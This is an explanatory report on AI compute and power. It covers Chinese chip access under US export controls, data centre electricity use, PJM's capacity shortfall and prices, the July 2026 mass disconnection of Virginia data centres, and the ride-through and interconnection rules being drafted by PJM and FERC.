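China has never faced strict controls for long, so the short lag between models does not show that they do not work. Nvidia kept designing weaker chips that it could still sell there, and Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad until November 2026. A company that loses its supplier can also keep training models on the chips it already has.

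The November 2026 rule on remote access should provide better evidence, because it cut off a large source of computing power on a known date. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Southeast Asian data centres soon had spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers had stopped renting some of it. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These are predictions from anonymous sources, and the companies may find other suppliers.

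American developers were making distillation harder in the same months, which could also slow Chinese companies. Chan told Lin that export controls and limits on distillation should affect different releases. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines an existing model, while a new flagship model needs a very large initial training run. If flagship models are delayed in 2027 while smaller updates stay on schedule, a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause.

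Comparing companies may help too. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot are more exposed to the controls. If only the smaller companies fall behind, a shortage of chips is again a likely cause, although the larger companies also have more money to find alternatives.

DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference. DeepSeek's next model, V5, will test how far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in training. The company plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh, and Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. If V5 comes close to the best American models, the controls on finished chips will matter less, but the controls on memory and chipmaking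 equipment will still limit how many chips Huawei can supply to other customers.

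## Do AI data centres leave the grid short of power and raise bills?

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but they are so concentrated that in a few places they strain the grid and raise other customers' bills.

People in this debate often confuse three quantities. Energy used over a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), determines how much fuel power plants burn. Demand at the busiest hour, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), determines how many power plants a region needs, because electricity is expensive to store. The third quantity is the power that lines and substations can deliver to one place. A region can have enough electricity for the year but run short on one hot afternoon, or have enough that afternoon but be unable to deliver it to the towns where the data centres are.

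### How much electricity do data centres use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024. Oeko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, a German study of about 6,700 sites, puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh or more. Data centres' consumption has grown about 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The IEA projects about 945 TWh for 2030, which would require growth of about 14% a year from the 2025 figure.

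A United Nations report estimates that AI accounts for about 20% of data centres' energy use and projects that this share will reach 40% by 2030, according to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. If both shares are right, AI's consumption would rise from about 100 TWh in 2025 to about 380 TWh in 2030 and account for about 60% of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

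For the United States, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest kind. Nobody publishes what each site uses, so they worked from its capacity:

- Total capacity: 403 sites × 39.9 MW on average ≈ 16,100 MW.
- Energy at full power all year: 16,100 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 141 TWh.
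- Energy at 58% of full power, their central assumption: about 82 TWh, or 1.8% of US electricity use.

Assumptions between 48% and 70% give 68 to 99 TWh. The study leaves out many sites, and its data end in April 2025. More than twice as many large data centres now operate in the country, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*. The available data also do not separate electricity used for AI from electricity used for other computing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*.

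Data centres use a larger share of electricity in some states than they do nationally. The study's sites in Oregon used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold there, and those in Virginia 15.5%, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*. Dominion, Virginia's largest electricity company, estimates that all data centres, including those outside the study, bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports that about 40% of the study's 82 TWh went to sites on a single grid, PJM.

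### PJM's capacity auction

PJM operates the largest grid in the United States. It serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. PJM also runs a capacity auction, which pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

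PJM first forecasts that year's highest demand, then adds a reserve large enough that it should have to cut customers off only about once in ten years. Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and so do customers who will cut their use on request (demand response). PJM gives each plant credit only for what it can probably deliver when the grid is under most stress. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and normally everyone it accepts receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

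In July 2026, PJM held the auction for the year from June 2028 to May 2029 and could not buy enough. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Capacity PJM needs | 156,013 |
| Capacity bought in the auction | 138,318 |
| Capacity that some utilities supply for themselves | 10,864 |
| Shortfall | 6,831 |

The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day. The price for 2024/25, four years earlier, was $28.92. PJM agreed the cap with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets. PJM calculated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, for only 77 MW more supply. The cap therefore saved buyers $13.3 billion with almost no loss of supply, at least in this auction. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment,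 and power companies might have made different offers without one. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW.

Growth in data centres is large enough to explain the whole shortfall. PJM's forecast of their demand at the peak hour rose from 7,927 MW for 2025/26 to 21,470 MW for 2028/29, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The increase of about 13,500 MW is twice the shortfall, and data centres make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/29.

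Supply has also changed. T&D World reports that owners have closed about 15 GW of power plants since 2022. For 2025/26, PJM introduced a method that counts less of the same plant's capacity as supply. With more plants or the old method, the same data centres would have caused a smaller problem.

PJM (2026) says that in 2028 it would have "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", but the shortfall does not mean that it expects blackouts. It still expects capacity 14.7% above peak demand, compared with a target of 20%, and it planned a special purchase of extra supply before 2028.

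### How close did PJM come to blackouts in 2026?

PJM needed federal help well before 2028. On 18 May 2026, during a heatwave when many plants and lines were out of service for maintenance, the energy secretary issued an emergency order. The order let PJM call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). A data centre running on its own generators leaves more grid power for everyone else. PJM could use this authority only as a last resort before rolling blackouts, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026).

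Two more orders followed on 30 June. One again covered backup generators (U.S. Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026), and the other directed PJM to run particular power plants. An order of 14 July combined both measures.

The hardest day was 2 July. *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026), a newsletter apparently by a retired grid operator, reconstructs it from PJM's public notices. At 5 p.m. PJM declared a level 2 energy emergency and called on all its demand response. At level 3, an operator is cutting customers off or about to. Demand paused, rose again, then began to fall just after 6 p.m., having peaked at about 162,700 MW. PJM thought that without demand response it would probably have passed the record of about 165,600 MW. PJM did not have to impose blackouts, but it had few other options left.

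Such conditions were still rare. When reserves run low, PJM's system adds a shortage charge to the price of electricity. PJM (2026) counted eight five-minute intervals with this charge in June and 41 in July. The July intervals add up to less than three and a half hours.

kilovar1959 argues that the real difficulty on 2 July was getting power to the area around Washington, not a lack of power plants. Over two days, PJM issued 22 warnings about 14 Dominion facilities, which meant that it might have to cut local demand if another piece of equipment failed. These warnings are good evidence of a local problem. The newsletter also points out that the grid's frequency stayed high all day, a sign that generation was keeping up with demand. But frequency is the same across most of eastern North America, so it does not show that PJM itself had power to spare. Prices above $500 per megawatt-hour everywhere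 in PJM suggest that the whole region was short of reserves as well.

Heat caused the peak, but data centres made it higher. If PJM's forecast for 2026/27 was about right, data centres drew around 12,000 MW that afternoon, or 7% of the total. It is unclear whether PJM ordered any of them onto backup generators. Many switched over by themselves later that month after a network fault, and switching in this way poses a different danger.

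### How much do data centres add to bills?

News reports have quoted very different figures for data centres' effect on power costs, often from the same company. The headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attributes the whole increase in wholesale power costs in early 2026 to data centres, but the underlying data from Monitoring Analytics (2026) show a 75.5% increase from all causes. Utility Dive (2026), also citing Monitoring Analytics, reports that data centres made up 9% of wholesale costs from January to July.

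| Monitor's figure | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | Rise in the wholesale cost of power, first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Includes fuel prices, winter demand and every other cause |
| 9.7% ($11.11 per MWh) | Part of the wholesale cost in January–June 2026 that data centres added through the capacity auctions | Leaves out their effect on energy and transmission costs |
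| 9% ($10.48 per MWh) | The same for January–July 2026 | The same |
| 38.2% ($6.3 billion) | Data centres' effect on capacity charges in the 2028/29 auction | Customers start paying these charges only in June 2028 |
| 46.2% ($29.4 billion) | The same for the last four auctions together | Covers capacity charges only, a minority of wholesale costs |

Energy, rather than capacity, accounted for most of the 75.5% increase. The cost of wholesale power rose by $58.75 per megawatt-hour, from $77.78 to $136.53, with energy contributing $42.89 and capacity $14.21. The monitor attributed higher energy prices mainly to fuel costs, transmission limits and the market power of some sellers, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* (2026). January was by far the most expensive month, averaging about $193, and the average had fallen to $85 by March.

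The 9% figure is more careful but probably too low. The monitor calculated it by comparing the actual auction results with what they would have been without data centres. It leaves out the cost of the more expensive plants PJM runs and the extra lines it builds because of data centres. The figure is also a share of the total cost, not of the increase. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power cost $38.34 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier. The $11.11 from data centres would be 29% of that increase if data centres had added nothing to the cost a year earlier, but they had already added some, because capacity prices jumped in June 2025.

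An extra $11.11 per megawatt-hour is noticeable but modest for a household. An average American home uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so it would pay around $117 more a year, or just under $10 a month, if its supplier passed on the full cost evenly. Many customers would see a smaller increase because some utilities own their power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices.

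Research on retail prices has found that growing demand can even make electricity cheaper. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that US states whose electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have lower price growth than other states. Much of every bill pays for lines and plants that already exist, so each customer pays less when a utility sells more electricity. Cheap electricity also attracts data centres, which could explain part of the pattern.

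These findings are compatible with the monitor's. Wiser and colleagues' data end before PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in June 2025. New demand lowers prices when a grid has spare plants and lines, and raises them when a utility has to bid for scarce capacity or build more.

### Would higher prices make developers wait?

A high capacity price should persuade some customers to use less at peak times or build elsewhere. It has almost no effect on the developer of an AI data centre. In August 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a 1 GW site costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the auction price of $325:

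- Capacity for a year: 1,000 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $119 million.
- Share of a $50 billion construction cost: about 0.24%.

Delay costs far more than capacity. If $35 billion of equipment lasts five years, it loses about $19 million of value a day, so a year of capacity costs about as much as leaving the chips idle for six days. At the $554.72 price that PJM calculated for an auction without a cap, a year of capacity would still cost only $202 million.

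When a new data centre pushes up the price of capacity, other customers bear most of the cost, because PJM pays the same price for nearly all capacity. Each increase of $10 per megawatt-day costs buyers in the auction about $505 million a year, of which a 1 GW site would pay less than 1%. Once the price reaches the cap, another gigawatt of demand increases the shortfall instead of the price, which raises other customers' risk of blackouts. Monitoring Analytics would move data centres to a separate auction so that they pay for their own capacity.

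### Are the demand forecasts too high?

PJM's customers pay for capacity to serve forecast demand, including demand from data centres not yet built. If those data centres never open, households will have paid for power plants they did not need.

Developers have good reasons to ask for more power than they will use. A company planning one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can connect first, and each utility may then include the project in its forecast. Some applicants are speculators who have no customer and hope to sell a site with a grid connection. London Economics, a consultancy, calculated in 2025 that for US forecasts to be right, the country's data centres would have to take about 90% of the world's new AI chips, far above their actual share. An environmental group that opposes new gas plants paid for the study, but the method is a useful check because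 a data centre without chips uses very little power.

Recent demand is another rough check on PJM's forecast for data centres, which rose by about 4,100 MW between 2025/26 and 2026/27. Utility Dive reports that average demand from all customers rose by only 2,061 MW between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. If other demand stayed level, data centres grew about half as fast as PJM expected. But other customers may have used less, and the forecast is for the peak hour of a year that had only just begun, so this comparison is inconclusive. Demand grew faster off-peak (2.6%) than at peak times (1.7%), as it would if much of the growth came from data centres, which run day and night.

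PJM must also have cut its forecast for everyone other than data centres by around 3,000 MW between the last two auctions, because its forecast for data centres rose by 4,400 MW but its total peak forecast rose by only about 1,400 MW. PJM now plans a public registry of sites that use at least 50 MW, according to T&D World, which should make duplicate requests easier to find. Finding them matters more for the long-term forecast, in which large new sites add about 70 GW by 2038. Even if half of that demand never appears, PJM will need far more new capacity than the 525 MW it secured in July.

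### Texas, Ireland and China

Texas shows that a grid with many data centres can meet record demand cheaply. *Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, served a preliminary record of 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, more than 5.5 GW above the old one, without a price spike. By contrast, PJM's price was above $1,100 per megawatt-hour at the peak on 2 July.

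Large customers probably helped. Texas bases their transmission charges on how much they use in the busiest 15 minutes of each of four summer months, so they save money by switching off or using batteries and their own generators when they expect a peak. Nieboer, an energy analyst, warns that a few summer days at around $70 per megawatt-hour will not pay for the plants that Texas may need in worse conditions. The state has no capacity auction to pay for them instead, so one good day in July is weak evidence of how the grid would handle a winter storm in 2030.

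Data centres use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in any American state except perhaps Virginia. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's statistics office. Most are around Dublin, where the network could not deliver enough power for more, so from 2021 the grid operator largely stopped agreeing to new connections there. The government also paid for temporary emergency generators, partly because old power plants were unreliable. Ireland was short of power at times of peak demand and short of network capacity around Dublin, and building wind farms on the west coast could not fix either problem quickly.

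China has much less trouble finding electricity for AI, and its developers find chips harder to get than power. It added about 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, roughly twice the total capacity in PJM, although most of it was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants. Its data centres used about 100 TWh that year, around 1% of the country's electricity. Most users live in the east, but much of the cheap power is in the north and west, so the government encourages companies to build sites there, such as Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

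## Why is it dangerous when data centres disconnect from the grid at once?

A sudden fall in demand can endanger a grid, as can too much demand. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia stopped drawing nearly 3,900 MW from the grid in about a minute and a half, although PJM had not asked them to. Less than three weeks earlier, PJM had used all its demand response to get through a heatwave. There was no blackout, but PJM had never lost so much data-centre demand so suddenly.

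### What happens when demand disappears

Power plants must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because the wires store almost none. Most plants generate it with heavy rotating machines, which in North America keep the current alternating at a frequency of about 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If customers suddenly use less, the plants keep producing the same power for a few seconds, and the surplus speeds up the machines, which raises the frequency across the whole grid.

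Voltage also rises, mostly near the lost demand. Voltage drops along heavily loaded lines, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the data centres disconnect, the drop shrinks but the capacitors keep raising the voltage until an operator or an automatic control switches the capacitors off.

High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants and large customers disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high. Voltage rises further if more customers disconnect, but the loss of power plants can turn a surplus of electricity into a shortage within seconds. Spain and Portugal had a blackout on 28 April 2025 after high voltage caused power plants to disconnect one after another. Data centres did not cause the blackout, but it is the clearest recent example of high voltage bringing down a large grid.

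### Why do so many sites leave together?

Most servers can run for only about a fiftieth of a second without power. A data centre therefore has batteries that take over within milliseconds and keep the servers running while diesel generators start. Savalia (2026), who has designed such systems, describes this sequence in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A site can usually return to grid power almost at once after one brief dip in voltage, but after several dips, some control systems treat the grid as unreliable and move the site to its generators until staff switch it back.

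Utilities often cause several voltage dips in a row. Many short circuits on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and reconnects it to see whether the fault has gone. If the line is broken, each reconnection causes another short circuit and another dip.

A short circuit lowers voltage over a wide area, so neighbouring data centres are hit by the same dips simultaneously. If they have similar settings, they disconnect together. Northern Virginia is especially exposed because its data centres are concentrated in Loudoun and Prince William counties, with maximum demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW respectively.

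### The warning in 2024

On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Attempts to reconnect the line produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, and data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident.

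NERC found that the customers' own protection, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of the lost demand, according to POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*. Some sites counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. In its incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, but that the risk would increase as data centres grew. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for the loss of so many customers. NERC advised them to account for this risk and keep such losses within what the grid could tolerate.

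Another 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid in February 2025. Similar losses have followed faults in Texas since 2023, though most involved cryptocurrency mines, according to conference slides published by NERC (2026).

### What happened on 22 July 2026?

The fault began with badly tightened bolts, which apparently caused a joint on another 230-kilovolt line to overheat until a wire pulled free. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of the next half hour and preliminary findings from Dominion.

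| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Equipment at each end of the line tries to reconnect it and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |
| 08:06 | PJM has brought the imbalance back within its limit |
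| Within 30 minutes | Data centres have returned to the grid |

The utility's protection worked as designed and cleared each short circuit within two or three cycles of the current (33–50 milliseconds). But the data centres went through at least four dips in 21 seconds before the first large loss. That fits the counting rule NERC found two years earlier, although Dominion has not confirmed that counting was the cause this time.

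The cause of the second wave is less clear. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, from the grid operator's news site, attributes it to the high voltage that followed the first wave, but it also came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line. The timings do not fully agree either. PJM's measurements show that demand across its whole territory had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. If high voltage did cause the second wave, then some data centres disconnecting can cause others to disconnect that would have stayed connected through the original fault.

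Early reports of the total loss ranged from 3,000 to 3,800 MW. PJM's latest figure is nearly 3,900 MW. Dominion's preliminary estimate is 3,869 MW, although its figures for the two waves add up to 200 MW more. Dominion lost 22% of its demand. The loss equals 60% of the combined maximum demand of the two northern Virginia clusters, so most of their data-centre demand probably disconnected.

PJM told power plants to reduce output. Meanwhile the surplus flowed to neighbouring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds. Some capacitor banks switched off automatically, and operators used other equipment to bring the voltage down. PJM corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes NERC's standards allow.

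### How close was it to a blackout?

Frequency was never close to a dangerous level. It peaked at 60.092 Hz, while under PJM's proposed rules data centres would be expected to operate continuously at up to 61.2 Hz. The grid that covers eastern North America is so large that even losing 3,900 MW of demand changes its frequency only slightly. Voltage was the more serious risk, because all the lost demand was in one small area.

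In August PJM said that the event had caused no significant reliability impacts, but in November, when it asked for new rules, it said that such events had posed "serious threats". The August description fits the measurements better, but PJM has good reason to worry about the next event because the largest loss has more than doubled in two years. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). David Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, called the situation "unsustainable" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

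Someone could also make many data centres disconnect at once on purpose. PJM mentions coordinated malicious acts as a risk in *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). A government that wanted to shut down many data centres at once would face the same problem, so it would need to let them reduce demand gradually.

### Power swings during training

AI training can disturb the grid even when every data centre stays connected. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then all pause to exchange results or save a copy of the model. Their power use falls at each pause and jumps when they resume.

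Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that power use across the data centre could change instantly by tens of megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 16,000 chips draw about 24 megawatts, so nearly the whole cluster must stop or start to cause a swing that large. Clusters of 100,000 chips or more could cause much larger swings.

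These swings are far smaller than the loss on 22 July, but they can repeat every few seconds for months. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally oscillate against each other, typically between once every ten seconds and a few times a second. If a training run pauses at a similar rhythm, it can strengthen these oscillations, much as well-timed pushes make a child's swing go higher. ESIG, a non-profit association of grid specialists, lists such oscillations among the risks from large computing sites. NERC says it has observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

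Engineers can smooth the swings at several points:

- **Chips.** Nvidia's newer systems limit how fast power use can rise, and can keep chips busy with useless work when a job stops so that power falls gradually. This wastes some electricity.
- **Power supplies.** Nvidia's GB300 racks store about 65 joules per chip in capacitors. That covers a 1-kilowatt swing for 65 milliseconds (65 ÷ 1,000 = 0.065 seconds), enough for brief pauses but not for saving a model.
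- **Batteries.** Large batteries can cover swings that last seconds or minutes. xAI installed Tesla batteries at its Memphis site partly for this purpose.
- **The whole site.** An operator can start and stop jobs in stages, and a grid operator can limit how fast a site's demand may change. PJM plans to develop such limits in early 2027, according to Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*.

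### What would the new rules require?

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 MW or more, to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year to comply, or a year from the start of commercial operation if that is later.

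The draft that PJM (2026) published in September, which was still open to revision before the filing, set these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

After a dip within these limits, a site would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It could not switch to its generators just because a set number of dips had occurred, unless its equipment needed such a rule. In that case, the site would have to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

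The short circuits on 22 July lasted at most 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the time that the draft requires sites to stay connected during even the deepest voltage dips. A site that complied would therefore have stayed connected through all of them. But because there were at least six in 81 seconds, it would have had no margin if it relied on the exception for counting. Without the first wave of disconnections, voltage would not have risen enough to cause a second.

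Existing sites are the hardest to deal with, because their owners bought battery systems to protect servers, not to support the grid. Changing a setting may be enough at some sites, but others may need new equipment. ESIG warns that applying requirements retroactively is costly and technically difficult, as the industry learned with wind and solar farms, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

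Owners may also object that staying connected puts their customers' work at risk. This objection is weak for the deepest voltage dips, because the draft would let a site run its servers on batteries and return to the grid afterwards. It is stronger for dips to between 50% and 90% of normal voltage, because the site would have to keep drawing grid power throughout, and a battery system designed to take over completely might not allow that.

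Texas has been more lenient. Its grid operator exempts many sites that were already running, or had signed connection agreements, before mid-November 2025. According to Egan and Choi, it will also not fully enforce its rule for dips to 50–80% of normal voltage until 2028. A similar exemption in PJM would leave out the data centres that disconnected in July, so PJM has a strong case for including them. PJM's draft would let it give a site only 90 days to comply if the site was contributing to instability, though PJM was considering extensions.

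NERC's proposal would do less at first. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing sites by the end of 2026. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). According to PJM's August summary of the plans, owners and operators of sites of 50 MW or more would have to register with NERC, and planners would have to specify the data they need to predict how a site will respond to a fault. This first phase was not expected to set a minimum time for staying connected, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. Both NERC's first standards and PJM's rules need FERC's approval.

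## Who decides which data centres get power?

In the United States, local, state and federal authorities share control over which data centres get power. Local governments decide whether a developer may build on a site, states regulate the utility that supplies it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate grid. As power has become scarce in some regions, these authorities have argued about who should wait, who should pay and who should be cut off first.

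### From request to switch-on

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. The utility adds the site to a computer model of its grid and checks whether any lines, transformers or voltages would exceed their limits. In PJM, each utility has its own procedure for this study. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), PJM itself checks only that local upgrades do not harm the wider grid.

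If the site needs new lines or a substation, the utility has to design them, get permits and order equipment. Other customers often share the cost. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's territory, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

Before building the equipment to supply a data centre, the utility usually wants a contract that protects it if the data centre opens late or never opens. Since July 2025, AEP Ohio has made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Its pending requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, so many were probably speculative. Once the equipment is in place, the utility starts supplying power, often in stages as the developer installs more servers.

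FERC thinks the grid connection study should take no more than 60–90 days. Building the connection takes much longer. Dominion said in 2024 that sites above 100 MW might wait up to seven years to be connected, while xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

| Authority | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Local government | Zoning and building permits |
| State | Retail prices and contracts, who may sell power to a data centre, routes of new lines |
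| FERC | Terms of interstate transmission, including how utilities study requests; wholesale power markets |
| Grid operator, such as PJM | Regional planning and daily operation, under rules that FERC approves |

PJM cannot turn away a data centre on the grounds that there are too few power plants to serve it. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to give PJM that authority, and FERC refused in March 2026. According to RTO Insider, FERC reasoned that PJM must identify capacity shortages but has no duty to solve them. FERC added that the monitor had raised "very important issues".

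### Building beside a power plant

Some developers tried to avoid the wait by connecting directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its link to the grid, an arrangement called co-location. FERC found that "significant delays" in PJM had made large customers prefer co-location, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. But PJM's rules were unclear about what these sites should pay and how much grid power they could use.

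On 18 December 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's rules were "unjust and unreasonable", the legal finding it needs before it can change them. It told PJM to offer three new services to co-located customers that can limit their use of the grid. Mondaq describes them:

- **Interim service** lets a site connect before the utility has finished its upgrades. PJM can cut the site's supply ahead of an emergency, and the customer does not pay for generating capacity in the meantime.
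- **Firm contract demand** guarantees a fixed number of megawatts, and the customer pays a penalty if it takes more.
- **Non-firm contract demand** supplies power when the grid has room, for periods of an hour to a month.

Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data centre beside 900 MW of generation. The data centre could buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan for only that 100 MW.

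This helps other customers only if the power plant is new. Ignoring reserves, an ordinary connection would add 1,000 MW to the demand PJM has to cover. If the data centre takes over an existing 900 MW plant, PJM's demand rises by 100 MW but its supply falls by 900 MW, so the shortage still grows by 1,000 MW. With a new 900 MW plant, the shortage grows by only 100 MW.

FERC also limited a practice called netting, in which customers subtract their own generation from their demand when the utility calculates their transmission charges. Such a customer may pay very little but still rely on the grid if its generator fails. In June 2026 FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on the demand a customer can net at one location, with exceptions for contracts that existed by 18 December 2025 and for some factories that use their generators' heat (National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load,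 Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026)).

### The orders of June 2026

The December order did not cover data centres that connect to the grid in the ordinary way, as most do. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked FERC to consider standard national rules for large customers. FERC instead sent separate "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators on 18 June 2026. Each had 60 days to explain why its existing rules were adequate or propose better ones, and could ask for 90 more. Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed.

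FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* lists measures FERC thought PJM's rules might need, including a non-refundable fee, proof of progress at each stage, and disclosure of similar requests for the same project. These measures would discourage duplicate and speculative requests. FERC also wanted developers to pay for upgrades built for them, and it wanted faster connections for those willing to use less power when the grid is under strain.

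The order to PJM claims exclusive federal authority over how utilities study requests for transmission service. It leaves states to set the terms of retail sales, decide which companies may make them, and regulate the siting and construction of data centres.

### Could PJM cut off new data centres first?

PJM had been working on its own plan since January 2026, when its board proposed that large new customers either bring their own generation or accept being cut off before others. The board's chair, David Mills, said "This is not a yes/no to data centers" in T&D World's *PJM Board Outlines Plans to Integrate Large Loads in 2026*.

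That summer, after its capacity auction came up short, PJM asked FERC to approve a detailed version. It would have applied to new sites of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. In a shortage, these sites would have had to cut demand before PJM called on the customers it pays to do so. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the sites would have been compensated at half the penalty rate for existing demand-response customers in a full emergency. PJM also planned to stop buying capacity, from the 2029/30 auction, for large new sites that brought none of their own.

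PJM argued that data centres were growing faster than anyone could build power plants. But it cannot disconnect an individual data centre itself, so it would have relied on utilities and states to carry out the cuts.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, saying it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC objected in particular to PJM telling states and utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC let PJM keep its registry of large sites, which opened three days later.

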